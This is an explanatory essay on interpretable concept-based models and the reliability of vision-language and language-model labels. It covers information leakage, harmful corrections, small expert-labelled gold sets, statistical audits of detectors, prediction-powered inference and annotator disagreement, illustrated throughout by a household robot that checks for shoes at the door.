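Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure only on artificial data with scores, but they cite a 2021 finding that true-or-false labels also leak, though less. Small leaks add up. Eight true-or-false labels have 256 combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the vocabulary has 112 labels.

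Rounding discards the detector's uncertainty, which ViPlan's planners and RM-VLM's reward machines could have used. Keeping that uncertainty can allow leakage, but leakage does harm only if a later step has learned to exploit it. RM-VLM updates its belief with a fixed formula that it never fits to the outcome. But OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards fit weights to the grader's probabilities, so a leak in those probabilities could affect the weights.

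### The case for leakage

Some researchers think the field worries too much about information leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the vocabulary is almost always incomplete. If nobody listed `scales`, for example, a model limited to the listed attributes will struggle to recognize reptiles. Either the missing information reaches the model some other way or the model is inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model just because its explanations use only the listed attributes.

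In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) observe that models with attributes chosen in advance often do significantly worse than ordinary networks once leakage is controlled. They instead take the attributes from what an ordinary network has already learned, and have a multimodal language model name them and label a subset of the images. They report that their models predict attributes more accurately than earlier ones. But as with any other label, the name that the language model gives a feature may not match what the feature detects.

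Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the model's internal values to retain all the information in the image about the answer that the listed attributes leave out. Localization requires the information about each listed attribute to be in one known place, so a person can change that attribute there without changing anything else. To encourage both, training adds a penalty for wrong answers the model gives after the predicted attributes are all replaced with the true ones.

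The main demonstration uses the birds with only 22 of the attributes. One model uses those 22, and the other also has 500 unnamed values that it can fill with whatever helps.

| | 22 attributes only | 22 attributes and 500 unnamed values |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of the attribute predictions (ROC, guessing gives 50) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The leaky model's attributes are as good as those of the model without leakage, its answers are much better, and it gains more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights behind each species in the two models, which shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

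This argument shows that leakage need not ruin the attributes, but about 26 points of accuracy come from 500 unnamed numbers that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a partial explanation is still useful and that a strict model with the same 22 attributes explains no more. That seems right if the user knows the explanation is partial, which is possible here because the design keeps the unnamed values separate from the named ones. Encoding the team name in `young` is worse because the explanation looks complete.

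The experiments also used human annotations. Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately sets aside the risk that a model learns misleading shortcuts, arguing that all neural networks share it, but this is the main risk for a detector that confuses doormats with shoes.

### Corrections that make things worse

Parisini and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a person corrects a leaky model. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but spread isn't one of the attributes, so the model learns to encode signs of it in the score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also deletes the information about spread, and the recommendation may get worse.

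*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) proves that correcting an attribute can increase a model's error by any amount, even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Benign leakage was supposed to prevent this. Espinosa Zarlenga is a co-author, so this is a refinement of the earlier argument by people sympathetic to it.

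This could happen with the hallway robot if its detector always missed shoes in the dark and one of the detector's unnamed values registered darkness. The last layer would learn that "no shoes, dark" usually means there are shoes, so the robot would remind the guest. If somebody then corrected the label to "shoes", the layer's output could be anything, because it was never trained on "shoes, dark", a combination the detector never reports.

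Verghese and colleagues point out that people rarely check all the attributes, since there may be hundreds. The training penalty for wrong answers after a full correction reduces the harm from correcting every attribute, but doesn't reliably reduce it when a person corrects only two or three. They add a second penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse, and report that the two penalties together substantially reduce the harm with no loss of accuracy.

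A logical rule has an advantage here, since no hidden value can change what follows from a corrected `shoes_at_door`.

### A few hundred expert labels

The most practical reply is to bring some experts back. *Concepts Worth Having* introduces VH-CBM, which needs expert labels for only a few hundred images. It doesn't average the experts' labels with the VLM's own answers. It uses the VLM only to judge which images are alike:

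1. The VLM turns every image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Similar images get similar embeddings.
2. Experts label the attributes of a small sample.
3. For each attribute, a Gaussian process (a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby examples and reports how uncertain it is) spreads the experts' labels to the other images. An image close to several with `buff throat` probably has one too.
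4. A linear layer learns to compute the answer from these predictions.

The system also uses the uncertainty to choose which attributes the experts should label next. Debole and colleagues started with 40 images and added 60 at a time until they had 340, which is 0.7% of the training images for the shapes, 1.4% for the faces and 7% for the birds. They also used a fourth collection, Derma, which contains photographs of skin lesions and where 340 images are 4.8% of the training images. The table gives the average F1 score of the predicted attributes, with VH-CBM using CLIP's embeddings.

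| Collection | Best model with VLM labels only | Ordinary model with the 340 images | VH-CBM with the 340 images | Ordinary model with all expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM's gain over VLM labels is large on every dataset except the birds, where Grounding DINO was already good. With under 1% of the bird photographs labelled, VH-CBM's attributes were about 32% better than CLIP's own scores. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated, with a calibration error between 0.02 and 0.04 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the models with VLM labels.

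The percentages understate the experts' work. Labelling every attribute in 340 bird photographs takes 38,080 judgments, though with VH-CBM experts label only the attributes whose predictions are uncertain. A much simpler method, a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings and a few labels, did as well as VH-CBM in two of the eight comparisons. The models VH-CBM was compared with still take their labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO, so the 2026 results don't show whether a current VLM would need the experts' labels.

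VH-CBM also worked with DINOv3, a vision model with no language component, and its bird attributes were then even better (0.89). The words `buff throat` therefore play no part in deciding which birds have one. The label's meaning comes from the experts' examples, which anyone who doubts it can look at, whereas nobody can look at how a VLM represents buff.

The method may not have removed leakage, however. On the birds, VH-CBM with CLIP predicted the species with an F1 of 0.80, while the model trained on all the expert labels got 0.69 despite predicting the attributes slightly better. Better embeddings may explain this, or the scores may carry information about the species that is unrelated to the attributes. The comparison measures disentanglement and calibration but not LEAK, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Disentanglement on the faces was 0.40, against 0.75 with all expert labels,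 which suggests that many of those attributes still carry information about one another.

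## Auditing the detector

A few hundred expert labels can improve a detector, as they do in VH-CBM. They can also show how far to rely on a detector that nobody intends to retrain. Anyone who wants to use a rule over propositions that a model has labelled can ask four questions about it:

| Question | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Can a person read the rule? | Read the formula, and make sure the system applies it as written |
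| Does each proposition's extension match its name? | Have people label a random sample of the same pictures |
| Why did the detector give this label? | Change the picture and see whether the label changes |
| Do the labels stay the same with another prompt wording or model version? | Label the same pictures again and count the changes |

Reading the rule takes by far the least work of any check, and it is enough to find `IsPlastic` among the juicer's preconditions, or the rubric criterion that rewards a doctor's assistant for leaving out a warning. But it gives no information about the labels, works badly when there are 150,000 criteria, and can mislead if the program applies something other than the formula, as NeuS-QA probably does.

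### Three hundred labels without an error

Suppose someone checks the detector for `shoes_at_door` on 300 randomly chosen pictures and finds no mistakes. If the detector mislabeled 1% of pictures, the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The error rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, if `n` randomly chosen labels contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about `3/n`.

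The bound covers one proposition, so a vocabulary of 40 needs 40 × 300 = 12,000 human labels, or about 17 hours of work at five seconds each. Using the same 300 pictures for all 40 propositions reduces the number of pictures needed but not the number of labels. Each bound also has its own 5% risk of being wrong, so 95% confidence that all 40 bounds hold at once requires about 665 clean labels per proposition, or 26,600 in total.

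Few detectors would pass this test, since even one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 labels right. Usually the sample will contain some mistakes and give an estimate of the error rate. For example, 15 errors in 300 labels mean a rate of about 5%, give or take 2.5 points. The "never" rule about shoes on the carpet needed an error rate of one frame in 34,000 to survive an hour of video. Confirming that rate would take about 100,000 labelled frames on which the detector made no mistakes.

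Published audits are usually much smaller. *BiasTrace* (2026) uses a language model to label kinds of behaviour in other models' reasoning, such as overthinking, and checks it on 86 examples labelled by people. Agreement is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was between 0.64 and 0.84 for four labels and between 0.30 and 0.46 for two others, and the researchers dropped two more that stayed below 0.3. Checking each label separately is good practice, and here it exposed weak labels that an average would have hidden. But with 86 examples, even a perfect score would only bound the error rate at about 3.5%.

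### Rare propositions

Random samples work poorly for a proposition that is rarely true. If one visitor in a hundred is a tradesperson, 300 random visits contain about three tradespeople, and a detector that always answers "no" to `tradesperson` would be wrong only on those visits.

The audit needs to bound the share of real tradespeople that the detector misses. To bound it at 10%, an auditor has to find 30 tradespeople, which means looking through about 3,000 random visits, and the detector has to recognize all 30. A bound of 1% requires 300 tradespeople and about 30,000 visits, again with no misses.

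Checking only the visits that the detector marked true takes less work, but it measures only false reports, because all the misses are among the visits marked false. Suppose the detector marks 100 of 10,000 visits true and all 100 are correct. Someone then checks 300 of the other 9,900 and finds no tradesperson. Up to 1% of the 9,900, or 99 visits, could still be misses, so the detector may have found only half of the tradespeople.

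It helps to oversample doubtful cases, such as those with middling scores. The labeller then has to record how likely each visit was to be picked, because a sample of difficult cases makes the detector look worse than it is.

### Why this label?

When a predicate is defined in code, a person can trace exactly why it produced a given label. In VisualPredicator's programs, that trace stops wherever the code queries a VLM.

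A VLM's stated reasons, even plausible ones, aren't good evidence of why it gave an answer. Bu and colleagues' café robot often chose the right action after writing a wrong account of what the person had done. Editing the picture is more reliable, for example by removing the shoes and leaving the doormat to see whether the answer changes. But each edit tests only one cue that somebody already suspects.

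Research on the internals of these models explains little beyond why their labels are unstable. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares a model's internal states for two prompts with the same meaning. The difference starts near zero and grows from layer to layer. Forcing it to zero at one layer made the outputs depend less on the wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) breaks a prediction into the effects of combinations of input words and measures how these effects change between prompts, for 50 open models. Both papers could help a developer choose a steadier detector, but neither method would explain to the household why the robot reported shoes in the hallway on Tuesday.

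### The same pictures with another prompt

Stability is easier to test because it needs no human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt about investors in several ways that kept its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms changed the annotations by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and rearranging the clauses produced differences of 8 to 28 points from the other wordings. Someone who tests only synonyms might therefore wrongly conclude that the prompt is stable.

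Model versions are harder to control. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, note that OpenAI offers models with "latest" in their names that change without notice. They recommend models with downloadable weights, since a researcher can save the exact version. The gold set also helps because its human labels don't depend on the model, so anyone can run a new version on the same pictures and compare its answers with the labels at almost no cost.

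Stable labels can still be wrong. Gemma 4 classified the same political advertisements three times, and its F1 scores were nearly identical but low: 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144.

### Conclusions that depend on the annotator

Social scientists use language models much as rule learners do. A model labels each text for a proposition, such as "this tweet is uncivil", and the researchers then use regression to look for a pattern in the labels, such as whether one party's tweets are more often uncivil. Social scientists have studied how the labels affect the conclusions more closely than anyone has for learned rules.

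The largest of these studies is *Large Language Model Hacking* by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025). They had 18 models label 37 annotation tasks from published research with five to seven prompts each, which gave 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if those labels showed an effect where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed an effect in the opposite direction.

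| Source of the labels | Finds a false effect | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk averages the first column with the sum of the next two. The smallest model is hardly better than random labels. The standard is strict because a few changed labels can push a borderline result across the threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found the most errors near that threshold, but errors were also common far from it.

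High accuracy didn't guarantee correct conclusions. On one essay task, some configurations had an F1 score of 93% but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when the errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose a detector mistakes house slippers for shoes, and only older guests bring slippers. It will be right about nearly all visits, but a researcher using its labels will wrongly conclude that older guests ignore the custom of taking off shoes.

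The choice of model and prompt also leaves a lot of room for cheating. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. With only the seven best models, the share was still 70%. For 68% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction.

All 18 models are now old, but newer ones also disagree. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models score the same job tasks for exposure to AI with the same rubric. The average scores differed by up to a factor of 3.6, and agreement was as low as 57%. In a county-level analysis using these scores, the estimated effect was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but insignificant with another's. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that top models with similar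 accuracy on two sets of difficult exam questions disagreed on 16% to 38% of the items, so similar benchmark scores are a poor reason to treat two detectors as interchangeable.

### Are the human labels right?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) disputes the assumption behind most of these comparisons, that a disagreement with a person is the model's mistake. The study took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies and 100 texts per concept. Thirteen language models, three people with political science training and 165 online workers labelled the texts from identical instructions. All but one older model agreed with the trained people about as well as those people agreed with one another. The models also disagreed mostly on the texts that divided the people, and clearer instructions increased agreement among all the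 annotators.

For the hallway, this suggests deciding whether sandals on a shelf count as "shoes at the door" before blaming the detector. The evidence is limited because the three trained people were the researchers themselves, and they wrote most of the instructions from descriptions in the articles, with a language model's help.

This can be true even though Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. They had removed every text on which the annotators disagreed, so ambiguity can't explain most of the models' errors. They also compared whole tasks, whereas Nakamura and colleagues compared individual texts. Models and people may have trouble with the same ambiguous texts, and the models' remaining errors on clear texts may be skewed enough to change a regression's result.

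### Correcting an estimate with a small gold set

If people have labelled part of the data, they can use that part to correct an estimate made from the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose a robot labels 10,000 recorded visits and finds that guests broke the shoe rule in 30% of them. People then check 500 randomly chosen visits and find the rule broken in 25%, where the robot found 31%. The robot overstates the rate by 6 points in that sample, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%.

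In symbols, with `f` for the model's label (0 or 1), `Y` for the human one, `N` unchecked cases and `n` checked ones, the estimate is

`mean of f over N cases − mean of (f − Y) over n cases`

and its 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

`1.96 × √(var(f − Y)/n + var(f)/N)`

The size of the correction depends on the net difference, but the width of the interval depends on all the errors, including those that cancel out. The table shows two detectors that both give 31%, compared with 25% from people.

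| Detector's errors on the 500 checked visits | Corrected estimate | People's 500 labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8% false reports, 2% misses | 24% ± 2.9 | 25% ± 3.8 |
| 16% false reports, 10% misses | 24% ± 4.5 | 25% ± 3.8 |

The better detector is useful, since people would need about 880 human labels to get an interval as narrow without it. With the worse one, ignoring the robot's labels would have been better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version that multiplies the model's labels by a number `λ`. Setting `λ` to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 uses the human labels alone. For the worse detector, a `λ` of about 0.3 gives an interval of ± 3.5 points.

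Tuning adds error when there are few gold labels, because the same labels are also used to choose `λ`. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that the tuned method beats the gold labels alone only if the model's labels correlate strongly enough with the gold labels. With `n` gold labels and normally distributed data, the correlation must be at least `1/√(n − 2)`, which is 0.19 for 30 labels and 0.04 for 500.

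In practice, such corrections need many human labels. Baumann and colleagues tested two related methods and found that they reduced the rate of false effects to about the intended 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected labels did. Using 1,000 human labels without a model gave a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used a model. Yang (2025), summarizing his own results, reports that a correction becomes worthwhile at 600 to 1,000 or more gold labels. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, likewise found that methods trade bias against precision at realistic sample sizes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating the required number of human labels before a study begins.

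The method makes no assumption about how the model works, so it suits a black box. It does assume that the checked cases are a random sample of the same population and that the detector was fixed before anyone saw their labels. Developers therefore can't base the correction on cases they used to tune a prompt, such as OpenAI's 518 labelled replies. The correction also moves the estimate towards the human labels, whatever their quality. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes using a second, independent rater to deal with noisy human labels.

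With these conditions met, the household can learn how often guests follow the custom, but not which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. The robot will still remind the wrong guest, and a rule learner will still receive the faulty traces. A learner could in principle rank its candidate rules by corrected scores, but with thousands of candidates and 500 gold labels, some bad rule would probably score well by chance.

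### One model that proposes and labels

In pix2pred and Vision-Language Programs, the same VLM suggests the propositions and then decides where they hold. This is convenient, and the model probably uses a word in the same sense both times. But it can't always label what it proposes, as `IsWood` and `IsMetal` showed.

The drawback of using one VLM to both propose and detect propositions is that its errors in the two tasks agree. Suppose that in the training pictures, the houses where people take off their shoes are exactly those with a doormat, and the VLM treats a doormat as a sign of shoes. It proposes `shoes_at_door` and marks it true wherever there is a doormat. The rule then fits every example, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. If a different detector labelled the pictures and responded to the shoes themselves, the rule would fit worse and somebody might investigate.

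Asking the model to check itself won't help much. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared the errors of different models, measuring overlap as the number of texts both misclassified divided by the number at least one misclassified. In one of their three datasets, the highest overlaps were between two prompts given to the same model.

A second language model is better, though by less than one would expect. In the other two datasets, the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.52 and 0.63, while independent errors would have given about 0.13 and 0.12. If two detectors were each wrong about 10% of pictures and their errors were independent, comparing them would expose nine of every ten mistakes the first one makes. With an overlap of 0.52, the comparison exposes only about three, because both detectors give the same wrong answer on the others.

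RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the researchers had trained on human labels for the task, did better. Five of the newer models all misclassified the same 298 tweets in a set that people had labelled civil or uncivil, and RoBERTa got 182 of those right. A majority vote would still have gone against RoBERTa. Some of these shared errors probably come from ambiguous texts, as Nakamura and colleagues would say, but ambiguity alone doesn't explain how RoBERTa could predict so many of the human labels on these tweets, unless it had picked up the coders' habits.

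Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people review the cases where models disagree. This is a good way to find unclear definitions, but it misses cases where the models agree and are wrong, so an audit also needs a random sample.

### Is it worth splitting the decision?

Defenders of these systems can point out that a gold set is much easier to build for shoes by the door than for rudeness, on which people rarely agree. If the robot makes a mistake, the trace narrows the error down to a label or the rule, and somebody can replace one detector or edit the vocabulary without changing the rest. The labelled pictures can also be reused for the next rule that mentions shoes.

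Where people do agree on the final decision, however, 300 labels are enough to test an end-to-end network, while a vocabulary of 40 propositions needs 12,000. The proposition labels show where the errors are and whether good decisions rest on leakage, but someone who only needs the decisions to be right might reasonably do without them.

Critics object that readable proposition names make people less likely to check the detector. A reader who sees `shoes_at_door` in a formula assumes the name is accurate and has no reason to wonder whether the detector is responding to doormats, whereas an unexplained score at least looks like something to treat with caution. The studies above don't test this objection, because they measured labels and not how readers respond to them. A review by Baumann and colleagues does suggest that researchers trust model labels without enough testing. Of the 93 papers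 on annotation with language models that they reviewed, 85 recommended it, and 48 of those 85 did not address how to validate the labels.

The two positions differ mainly over how people will use the design. Splitting a decision into propositions helps if somebody checks the propositions, but it is risky if people rely on the formula instead of checking them. A developer could reduce the risk by printing the audit beside the rule, so that a reader sees `shoes_at_door` with its miss rate, its false-report rate, the number of pictures checked and the model version.

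It isn't obvious who would audit the detector in a household robot. No family will label 12,000 pictures. The manufacturer could, but its 1% error bound would hold only for hallways like the ones it sampled. A family that keeps its shoes on a rack in the stairwell would still have to find out how accurate the detector is there.
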